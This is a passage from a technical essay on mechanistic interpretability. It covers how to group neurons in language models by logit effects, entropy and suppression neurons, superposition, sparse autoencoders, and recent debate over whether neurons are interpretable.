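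Another option is to score neurons at every position and link any two that matter for the same prediction. Five neurons per layer at each of 100 positions would give up to 15,000 entries and about 112 million pairs per prompt, roughly 10,000 times as many pairs as the last position alone would give. Most of these links would probably reflect topics that run through the whole text. I expect this method would need a much stricter test for chance than the current one, and nobody has shown that it finds useful groups.

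Attention heads are hard to add to the groups because each head determines both which earlier positions matter and what information is copied from them. Holding the attention weights constant, as Arora and colleagues do, preserves the routes for copied information but leaves out any neuron whose role is to change those weights. In the tiny model, the strength of attention depends on two inputs together, one at each position, so a graph of pairwise links between neurons cannot fully represent it. The graph would need links that join three or more nodes.

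A single attention head may also have several functions. Anthropic's informal notes from January 2024 describe a toy model that had to reproduce five attention patterns with only two heads. The model spread the five patterns across both heads in a way that closely resembles superposition among neurons. If real models do the same, it would be unclear whether a whole head can belong to just one neuron group, as it is with polysemantic neurons.

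Positions therefore cause problems for both kinds of grouping. A weight-based graph doesn't record where in the text each neuron acts, and a function-based method that compares activations at one position misses links between positions. The existing fixes work for individual prompts or templates.

### A neuron that makes sense only with the residual stream

In an MLP that classifies digits, the output layer receives only the activations of the last hidden layer. If one of those neurons responds to two different shapes, other neurons in the layer must carry the information that distinguishes them. In a transformer, the residual stream goes around each MLP block as well as through it, so that information need not be in any neuron.

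Anthropic's notes describe a one-layer model that the researchers trained to use few neurons at a time. One neuron responded mainly to three kinds of text: "it" followed by "'s", "and" followed by a slash, and "many" or "some" followed by "of". The researchers confirmed that no other active neuron indicated which of the three cases was present. The model still made reasonable predictions specific to each case, because its output depends on the neuron's contribution plus the rest of the residual stream.

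A neuron can be very useful even if its own activation doesn't distinguish the three inputs. Suppose each input has one suitable next token, and the neuron always raises the logits of all three tokens by 4. The rest of the stream gives the correct token a logit of 3, the other two −3, and a fourth, unsuitable token 4. Without the neuron, the correct token has a probability of 27%. With it, the logits are 7, 1, 1 and 4, and the probability rises to 95%.

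This undermines both weight-based and function-based grouping, because every neuron group leaves out the part of the residual stream that resolves the ambiguity. Ablation would show that the neuron matters in all three cases, but not how the model tells them apart. The example comes from a small model trained under unusual pressure to keep neurons inactive, so it shows that the arrangement is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is in a model like Llama.

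Anthropic also tried removing the route around the MLP block, so that the output depended on the neurons alone. The model performed much worse, and some neurons still had several meanings. One neuron was weakly active for personal pronouns and strongly active for the "m" in "diplomacy", and no other neuron was active to distinguish the two. The model predicted words such as "was" and "said" when the neuron was weakly active, and "acy" when it was strongly active.

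The notes give an example in which a single activation favours different outputs depending on its size. If three possible outputs have logits $x$, $3x - 3$ and $5x - 8$, an activation of 1 gives 1, 0 and −3, which favours the first output. An activation of 2 gives 2, 3 and 2, which favours the second, and an activation of 3 gives 3, 6 and 7, which favours the third. Separate entries for positive and negative activations would not distinguish these cases, because all three activations are positive.

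A more general fix is to group a neuron's uses instead of the neuron itself. Tigges and colleagues distinguish a neuron's roles by the components it interacts with, including those that drive it and those that use its output. A grouping could give each role its own entry, which might separate "many of" from "it's" if different parts of the model supply the information or use the result. Defining these entries would require tracing the circuit in each context, so much of the explaining would have to happen before the grouping starts.

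## What logits mean for ten digits and for a vocabulary

A digit classifier has ten logits, one for each digit, and only one digit can be right. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 logits, one for each token, and several tokens may be good continuations of the same text. A common word like "on" often has four tokens, with or without a capital letter and with or without a space in front (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024). A single token also rarely matches the concept of interest. For example, no token means "a word that begins with a vowel", so the "an" neurons have to raise many logits at once.

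The number of logits matters for grouping because researchers often describe what a neuron does by listing the logits it changes. "Raises 3 and lowers 8" may be a nearly complete description of a neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, but the full description of a neuron in Llama is a list of 128,000 numbers.

### The direct logit effect

A neuron's direct logit effect is the part that goes straight from the residual stream to the unembedding, without passing through later layers. If neuron $u$ has activation $n_u$ and output vector $w_u$, the direct effect is

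$d_u = \frac{n_u}{\sigma} W_U w_u$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and $\sigma$ is the size of the final residual stream, by which the model divides before computing the logits. Since $n_u$ and $\sigma$ are single numbers, the pattern across tokens depends only on $W_U w_u$, which researchers can calculate from the weights without running the model on any text.

The formula holds $\sigma$ fixed, but removing a component also changes $\sigma$. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025) measured the resulting error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. The error averaged 49% of the size of the true direct effect, and fell to zero in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to use a constant in place of $\sigma$. The approximation seems to be much better for most neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language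 Models*, 2024) compared the effects of 100 random neurons with $\sigma$ fixed and with $\sigma$ free to change, and found no significant difference. The exceptions are the confidence-regulating neurons described below.

Comparing raw logit effects can give badly wrong groups because softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. Suppose one neuron changes three logits by (2, 0, 0) and another changes them by (0, −2, −2). Both neurons change every probability in the same way, since subtracting each vector's mean gives (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) for both. But the cosine similarity of the raw vectors is 0, so a clustering algorithm would treat the neurons as unrelated.

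Uncentred effects can also make neurons that favour different tokens look similar. The effects (11, 10, 10) and (10, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.997, but after centring it is −0.5. Any method that groups neurons by their logit effects must therefore centre the effects first. Subtracting the average row of the unembedding from every row does this for all neurons at once.

Digit classifiers have the same problem. Lange and colleagues' output sensitivity multiplies uncentred logit derivatives, so it would give the first pair of neurons above a similarity of 0. Their loss Hessian avoids the problem because the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ maps any constant vector to zero.

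Writing out the direct effects of all 458,752 neurons in Llama would take 59 billion numbers, but comparing them does not require this. If $W_c$ is the centred unembedding, the dot product of two neurons' effects, apart from their activations and $\sigma$, is

$w_u^\top (W_c^\top W_c) w_t$

and the matrix in brackets has only 4,096 rows and columns.

The number of logits affects how similar two effects must be for the similarity to be meaningful. Centring ten logits leaves nine dimensions, where two random vectors have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.27. Llama's logit effects can fill up to 4,096 dimensions, where the average is about 0.012. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in a digit classifier but might be striking in Llama. Trained unembeddings amplify some directions more than others, so a fair baseline would pass random vectors through the real unembedding.

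Plain centring also counts every token equally, so a fragment of a Thai word matters as much as "the", even in English text. On a particular prompt, a small change $d$ in the logits changes the log-probability of token $k$ by about

$d_k - \sum_m p_m d_m$

so the mean that matters is weighted by probability. Two neurons that differ only on tokens with almost no chance of coming next do the same thing on that prompt. Weighting tokens by how common they are would be a compromise between the two kinds of mean, but would make functions that involve rare tokens harder to find.

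### Effects that pass through later layers

In a digit MLP with two hidden layers, neurons in the first layer affect the logits only through the second layer, and neurons in the second affect them only directly. In a transformer, every neuron before the last MLP block can affect the logits both directly and through later layers.

An early neuron's direct effect on the logits can be unreadable even if the neuron has a clear function, because its output may mainly serve as input to later layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium that reduces the output of an attention head in layer 5 by making the head attend more to the start of the text, where there is little to copy. The tokens that the neuron directly raises or lowers would not reveal this effect. Shilov and colleagues found a group in Llama's first seven layers that detects the plural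 "-s". When they switched it off after "Finally, some NGOs", the top prediction changed from "are" to "leaders". Such a group can affect the choice of verb by marking the noun as plural for later layers, without directly raising the logit for "are".

Including indirect effects takes much more computation. A backward pass approximates every neuron's total effect at once, but only on one output, so a digit classifier needs ten passes per image. For Llama, even measuring effects on the 4,096 numbers of the final residual stream, instead of on every vocabulary logit, would take 4,096 passes per prompt. Reducing the output to a single number first is therefore attractive, and Shilov and colleagues do this by using the log-probability of the top prediction.

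### Neurons that suppress tokens

The shape of a neuron's direct effect across the vocabulary can indicate what kind of neuron it is. One useful statistic is kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate:

$\mathrm{kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{k=1}^{V} \left(\frac{z_k - \mu}{s}\right)^4 - 3$

Here $z_k$ is the effect on token $k$, $V$ is the number of tokens, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. Skewness uses the third power instead of the fourth and does not subtract 3. It shows whether the extreme values are mostly positive or negative.

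*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses these statistics to tell three kinds of neuron apart. The last column gives what the statistics would be in idealised cases:

| Kind | Example in GPT-2 Medium | Idealised case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years | Raises one token in 1,000: kurtosis 995, skewness 32 |
| Suppression | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket | Lowers one token in 1,000: kurtosis 995, skewness −32 |
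| Partition | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest | Raises half and lowers half: kurtosis −2, skewness 0 |

Digit classifiers also have neurons that count against a digit, but none of the published groupings describes neurons that suppress an answer precisely when it is likely to be right. In GPT-2 Medium, suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. The researchers suggest that these neurons respond when a year, for example, is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a well-calibrated estimate.

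Methods that use correlations, such as Watanabe's, can give the wrong sign for a neuron's effect. A neuron that suppresses years would be active when years are likely, so it could correlate positively with the outputs it lowers. Someone reading its correlation profile would then conclude that it promotes years.

In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more common at the very end of the network. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) looks for these neurons in models that run one block of layers several times. In most of these models, the neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once. In Ouro, they also appear in the repeated block, where the same neuron's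 output can go to the unembedding after the last pass but to more layers after earlier passes, so a single direct effect per neuron cannot describe both cases.

Late suppression can make predictions worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies models that count characters in a word, and finds that the correct count is present in the middle of the network but is suppressed near the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last MLP block lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 8 percentage points, and the attention heads just before it lowered it by about 9. These measurements concern whole blocks, so they do not show whether a small group of neurons is responsible.

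### Neurons that regulate confidence

Another kind of neuron changes how confident the model is while hardly changing which token it favours. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. The neuron's weights were among the largest in the model, yet its direct effect varied less across tokens than any other neuron's. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them should be useful.

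The division by $\sigma$ explains this. The neuron adds a large vector that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This increases $\sigma$, which shrinks all the logits. Suppose three logits are 4, 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles $\sigma$, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, goes up. Researchers therefore call these entropy neurons.

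Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation in several models. They found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to almost zero, and that the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Holding $\sigma$ fixed removed much of these neurons' effect on the loss. Changes in $\sigma$ accounted for about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so something else must also contribute in those two.

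GPT-2 Small also processed passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which makes the model very confident during the second half. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation from the first half lowered the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too confident. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

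Baroni and colleagues found further evidence for the role of $\sigma$ by replacing it with a constant in a copy of GPT-2 Medium. Switching off the three strongest entropy neurons then no longer affected the loss. The model also became overconfident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Fine-tuning alone also weakened the neurons' effect considerably, but did not eliminate it.

The mechanism also appears in sparse autoencoder features, not only in single neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some features in the directions the unembedding ignores change the entropy far more than random features do, although others in those directions have almost no effect.

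It is less clear whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in base and post-trained models, and takes this as a sign that they cannot explain the difference. But the comparison covers only weights. Neurons with the same weights could still be more or less active after post-training, which would change the model's confidence.

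Stolfo and colleagues also found token-frequency neurons, which directly raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. They affect the whole vocabulary, not just tokens related to a particular subject. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the actual token frequencies, because without the neuron the model favours common tokens too much.

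The digit MLPs described earlier do not normalise anything before the logits, so they cannot have entropy neurons that work through $\sigma$. A grouping method that works well on these MLPs could therefore still fail on entropy neurons in language models. Grouping by direct logit effect is especially unsuitable because an entropy neuron's direct effect is close to zero, so its cosine similarity to other neurons depends on small leftover effects that have little to do with its function. Measures that include changes in $\sigma$, such as the effect on a token's log-probability, avoid this problem.

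### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) argue that high kurtosis indicates a neuron with a single concept. They examined neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had found to promote one concept each. The median of these neurons had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In a newer OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply soon after it began, so it reflects something learned.

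Their method, ROTATE, uses this signal to split a neuron with several concepts into parts:

1. Starting from one of the neuron's weight vectors $w$, search for a direction $v$ that has high kurtosis across the vocabulary but stays close to $w$. The search minimises $-\lambda \log(1 + \mathrm{kurt}(W_U v)) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of kurtosis.
2. Hide the tokens that stand out most in the result, so that the next search has to find something else.
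3. Repeat, 50 times in the main experiments.

Avrahamy and colleagues call each direction a vocabulary channel. To test the channels of a neuron's gate vector, they used language models to describe each channel and then write sentences that did or did not fit the description. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the fitting sentences. In layer 18 of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, 71% of channels passed, compared with 49% for the best alternative based on a sparse autoencoder and 25% for a random baseline. In layers 4 and 8, only about half passed, which fits the expectation that early neurons are harder to read through the vocabulary.

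Reading the neuron's vector directly, by taking its top 50 tokens, then the next 50 and so on, worked much worse than ROTATE. On a sample of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, 10% of the resulting descriptions passed, compared with 46% to 47% for ROTATE. Most of the tokens that stand out in ROTATE's channels rank far down the neuron's original list. Their median rank in Gemma was 122,302 out of 256,000, about what random tokens would have, so the token lists alone are no evidence that a channel belongs to the neuron. The evidence for that link comes from the sentence tests.

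The evidence about a neuron's output is less direct. Avrahamy and colleagues inserted the output vector into a prompt as if it were a token and looked at which words the model generated. Removing one channel from the vector made that channel's words 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. The experiment shows that the channels are separable, but it does not measure how the neuron changes predictions on ordinary text.

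For grouping, kurtosis is more useful for finding some neurons with narrow functions than for ruling others out. A neuron that raises a fifth of the vocabulary equally has a kurtosis of 0.25, almost the same as a bell-shaped distribution, even if those tokens are exactly the words that begin with a vowel. The partition neurons above also have one clear function and low kurtosis. High kurtosis can also occur without any concept behind it, because tokens that the model rarely saw in training can have extreme unembedding vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known tokens of this kind, and acknowledge that their method does not cover neurons that regulate confidence.

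### Accuracy, log-probability and KL divergence

Researchers can also group or test neurons by a single number that summarises the change in the output. In digit classifiers that number is often accuracy, and Hod and colleagues compare the drop in accuracy across the ten classes. If each token in a 128,000-token vocabulary is a class, a test set of a million tokens would average only about eight examples per class, and most classes would have far fewer because common tokens make up so much of any text.

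Accuracy also misses many changes. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and switching off each of three neurons has these effects:

| Effect of switching the neuron off | New probabilities | Top token changes | Change in log-probability of the original top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the first token's logit by 1 | 27%, 37%, 22%, 15% | Yes | −0.62 | 0.12 |
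| Doubles all the logits | 72%, 18%, 7%, 3% | No | +0.37 | 0.14 |
| Moves probability from the second token to the third | 50%, 5%, 35%, 10% | No | 0 | 0.28 |

Accuracy can register only the first neuron. The log-probability of the top token also registers the second, which regulates confidence. KL divergence registers all three and ranks the third highest. All these measures apply after softmax, so none of them needs centring. For small changes, KL divergence is about half the probability-weighted variance of the logit effect:

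$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_k p_k (d_k - \bar{d})^2, \quad \bar{d} = \sum_k p_k d_k$

Shilov and colleagues found a group of two neurons in layer 29 of Llama that suppress the token "fraction" and related ones. After the words "we could conceivably give", switching them off raised the probability of "fractions" from 21% to 74%. "Fractions" was the top prediction both times, so this change would not have affected accuracy.

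Neither KL divergence nor one token's log-probability shows which other tokens gain or lose probability, so two neurons with equal scores may have entirely different effects. Full logit effects do show this, and comparing them produces different groups. For example, a method that compares logit effects would group a neuron that raises the logits for years in history books with one that raises them in lists of references. Shilov and colleagues' method would rarely link the two, because they matter for different predictions. This matches the split between upstream and downstream groups in digit classifiers.

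A group can also fail a test because it was built using a different measure. Shilov and colleagues choose neurons by their estimated effect on the top token's log-probability, then test the groups by KL divergence. If the neurons in the table act directly on the logits, the estimated effect is 0.28 for the third neuron and 0.5 for the first, although switching off the third changes the whole distribution more than twice as much as switching off the first. Neurons that mainly affect the probabilities of other tokens are therefore less likely to enter the graph. A group without them may fail the sufficiency test even if it contains every neuron that matters for the top token.

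## Whether a neuron belongs to one group

Most of the grouping methods described so far put each neuron in exactly one group. That makes sense if each neuron has one main function, but for several years most interpretability researchers believed that many neurons do not. Researchers at Goodfire, an AI startup, and at Anthropic reopened the question in late 2026 by publishing evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than the field had thought.

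### Polysemanticity and superposition

Some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things, a tendency called polysemanticity. Superposition is one explanation for it, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same, because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one producing the activations (1, 1) and the other (1, −1). Both neurons react to both features, so both look polysemantic, even though the layer has as many neurons as features. The features don't interfere with each other because their directions are perpendicular. A neuron can also have several meanings if its effect depends on how active it is, as in the earlier example where activations of 1, 2 and 3 each favoured a different output.

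In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The concepts could be five directions spaced 72° apart around a circle. Later neurons would detect a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. If only "dog" is active, the result is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies only "dog".

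Problems arise when two concepts are active together. If "dog" is at 0° and "heart" at 144°, their sum points to 72°, which is the direction for "apple". The dot product is then 0.62 for "apple" but only 0.19 for "dog" and for "heart". Superposition therefore works only if the features are rarely active at the same time. Having more neurons also helps. In an Anthropic experiment that the same article describes, a small model had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. Two random directions in 30 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15, so most pairs of features would interfere much less than in the circle.

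Superposition makes neurons hard to group because unrelated features can share a neuron as long as they rarely occur together. A researcher who knows one of a neuron's functions can therefore infer almost nothing about the others. A method could still put the neuron in the group for its most common function, but switching off that group would then disrupt functions unrelated to the group's name.

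### The move to sparse autoencoders

Early attempts to interpret neurons in language models went badly. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A 2023 OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which look for features in a layer's activations $a$. In the basic version,

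$f = \max(0, W_e a + b), \quad \hat{a} = W_d f + c$

and training minimises

$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. Because $f$ usually has many more entries than $a$, the autoencoder could in principle recover all five concepts from the two neurons above. Any neuron can contribute to any number of features, so the method doesn't require each neuron to have a single function.

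The drawback is that researchers then study an approximation of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying a circuit would require autoencoders at several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse. The features may also reflect the data rather than the network, and Anthropic could not resolve this question even for MNIST classifiers.

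### A second look at image networks

Cammarata helped find the classic evidence for superposition and now thinks he misread it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he believes that the InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape common to both. If he is right, the neuron detects a single feature that people had mislabeled, and it should also respond to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars.

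Cammarata and Chris Olah found another classic example in 2019, a circuit in the same network. A feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, which they took to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination, so it cannot be storing the car. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. The lack of other examples is weak evidence, since researchers largely stopped tracing neurons once they had accepted superposition.

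His experiments with retrained networks are more convincing. Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After he added architectural improvements later developed to help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the main reason for polysemantic neurons, the smallest networks should instead have packed the most unrelated things together.

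These results also suggest another explanation for some of the evidence against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons explain AlexNet, an early image classifier, less completely and less understandably than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so its neurons could be hard to interpret because of poor architecture rather than superposition.

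The implications of the retrained networks for language models are less clear. The last layer of an image classifier feeds a fixed list of labelled categories, which may encourage neurons to fall neatly into groups. The results show that a real network can work without superposition, but the small model with 400 features shows that training can produce it when features greatly outnumber neurons.

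### Neurons in recent language models

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

He attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's original function extends to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense given the previous one, but someone who sees only the trained neuron finds a spelling pattern and a topic with no obvious connection. A grouping method could reasonably put this neuron with those that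 detect spelling or those that detect home improvement.

Tigges and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from another model, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They describe three ways neurons could have turned out to be poor units of explanation. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might respond to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or no description might predict when and how strongly they are active.

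Their first result was that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, the limit described earlier. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies here, since a small rise in loss can correspond to a large loss of ability, especially in a model whose loss is already low.

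Tigges and colleagues measured how many functions a neuron has by tracing the small circuits around it and clustering them into groups, which they call modes. This applies a grouping method within a single neuron. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

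They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, these predictions undid 73% of the damage from switching it off, as a share of the most that the researchers thought could be undone.
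- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "places in America" would help pick out passages for a Colorado neuron. The simulation test is more demanding, since a vague description would not reproduce the token-by-token pattern, but it still covers only strong activations. This suggests leaving out weak activations before comparing neurons for grouping, because a correlation over all tokens includes many activations that hardly affect the output and that nobody can describe well.

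### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector to the residual stream, so they needed a way to describe that vector in words. The direct logit effect from the previous section is one way, but it does not account for what later layers do.

They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the basic measurement as nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer moves. For small nudges, a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, gives the response. The lens averages this matrix over many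 positions and prompts:

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final}}}{\partial x_\ell}\right]$

For a neuron in layer $\ell$ with output vector $w_u$, the reading is then

$W_U J_\ell w_u$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. This gives one number for each token, and the tokens with the largest numbers suggest what the neuron contributes. If its activation is negative, the signs reverse. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix would give the direct logit effect again, apart from scaling.

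Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the logit for "are" equals the second. A neuron that detects plural nouns writes (1, 0), so it has no direct effect on "are". If later layers on average add half of the first number to the second, the neuron changes the final residual stream by (1, 0.5), and the J-lens gives "are" a score of 0.5. The J-lens can therefore reveal the function of an early neuron whose direct effect is unreadable.

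The average can also hide effects that vary with context. If later layers added half of the first number in some contexts and subtracted half of it equally often in others, the score for "are" would be zero. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations and combines the matrices with learned weights. These weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can't show how a neuron's effect depends on the context.

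Using the J-lens and experiments in which they switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, Shone and Dunlap addressed three objections to neurons:

| Objection | Finding |
|---|---|
| One neuron responds to several unrelated inputs | A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| The representation of a concept changes between layers | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
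| Facts are spread over many neurons | Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but these generally represent concepts related to the fact |

The 1% figure concerns what neurons add, so it is consistent with the observation that they respond to unrelated inputs. The Llama neuron described earlier responds to both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel but adds "John" in both cases. An upstream measure of similarity could link it to neurons for hacking or for the Bible, while a downstream measure would link it to other neurons that raise "John". The finding therefore supports methods that group neurons by their effects much more strongly than those that group them by their responses.

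The third finding is a reason to keep grouping neurons. If a fact depends on many neurons, examining each one separately does not show which ones combine to produce it.

Neuron readings are also accurate enough for some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

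### Disagreement over what counts as one job

The 90% estimate depends on how strong an activation has to be before it counts. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron whose weak activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the era. If these count, the neuron has a broader job or several related ones. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a different standard from having one main job, because a neuron with three related jobs would pass.

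Faulty tools can also make neurons look more polysemantic than they are. Many of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool analyzed only earlier text, so it didn't detect the connection.

Researchers also have to decide how similar two jobs must be to count as one. Closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two. Cammarata thinks little in interpretability depends on this choice and cares more about why things share a neuron. But anyone who sorts neurons into separate groups has to choose, because the choice determines whether the two idioms belong in one group or two.

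Whether a neuron appears to belong to one group may also depend on the text used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and would like to see the Goodfire methods tested on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that has one function in ordinary text could have another in a jailbreak. The model's design also complicates the question, since inneratom-ai found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens.

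Some critics object to the conclusion as a whole. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

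Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label for each neuron doesn't explain how thousands of them produce an answer. Potts's criticism is fair for the language-model estimate, which Cammarata himself calls preliminary, but less so for the retrained image networks, where a prediction based on superposition turned out to be wrong.

### Groups that share neurons

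Researchers can group neurons without settling this dispute if they let the groups overlap, as Cao and colleagues did for image classifiers. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) developed such a method for language models and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small.

The method works on one MLP block at a time. It records the activations in a table $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token in a collection of text, and then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

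$\min_{Z,\, Y \ge 0} \lVert A - ZY \rVert_F^2$

The expression $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each column of $Z$ describes one feature by listing how much each neuron contributes to it, and each column of $Y$ lists how strongly each feature is present on one token. The researcher chooses the number of features, $k$.

Suppose three neurons have activations (2, 1, 0) on "Monday" and (2, 0, 1) on "Tuesday". With two features, the method can use these vectors as the columns of $Z$, so the first neuron belongs to both features. If each neuron could belong to only one group, the first neuron would be assigned to one day, and the other day's group would lose its most active neuron.

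The entries of $Y$ cannot be negative, so features can only add to each other. In earlier work on images, this kind of restriction tended to produce recognisable parts, such as eyes and noses. The entries of $Z$ can have either sign, hence the "semi" in the name. This suits gated neurons because the same neuron can contribute positively to one feature and negatively to another.

To find the two tables, the algorithm starts with random values and alternates between two updates:

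$Z \leftarrow A Y^\top (Y Y^\top)^{-1}$

$Y \leftarrow Y \odot \sqrt{\frac{(Z^\top A)^+ + (Z^\top Z)^- Y}{(Z^\top A)^- + (Z^\top Z)^+ Y}}$

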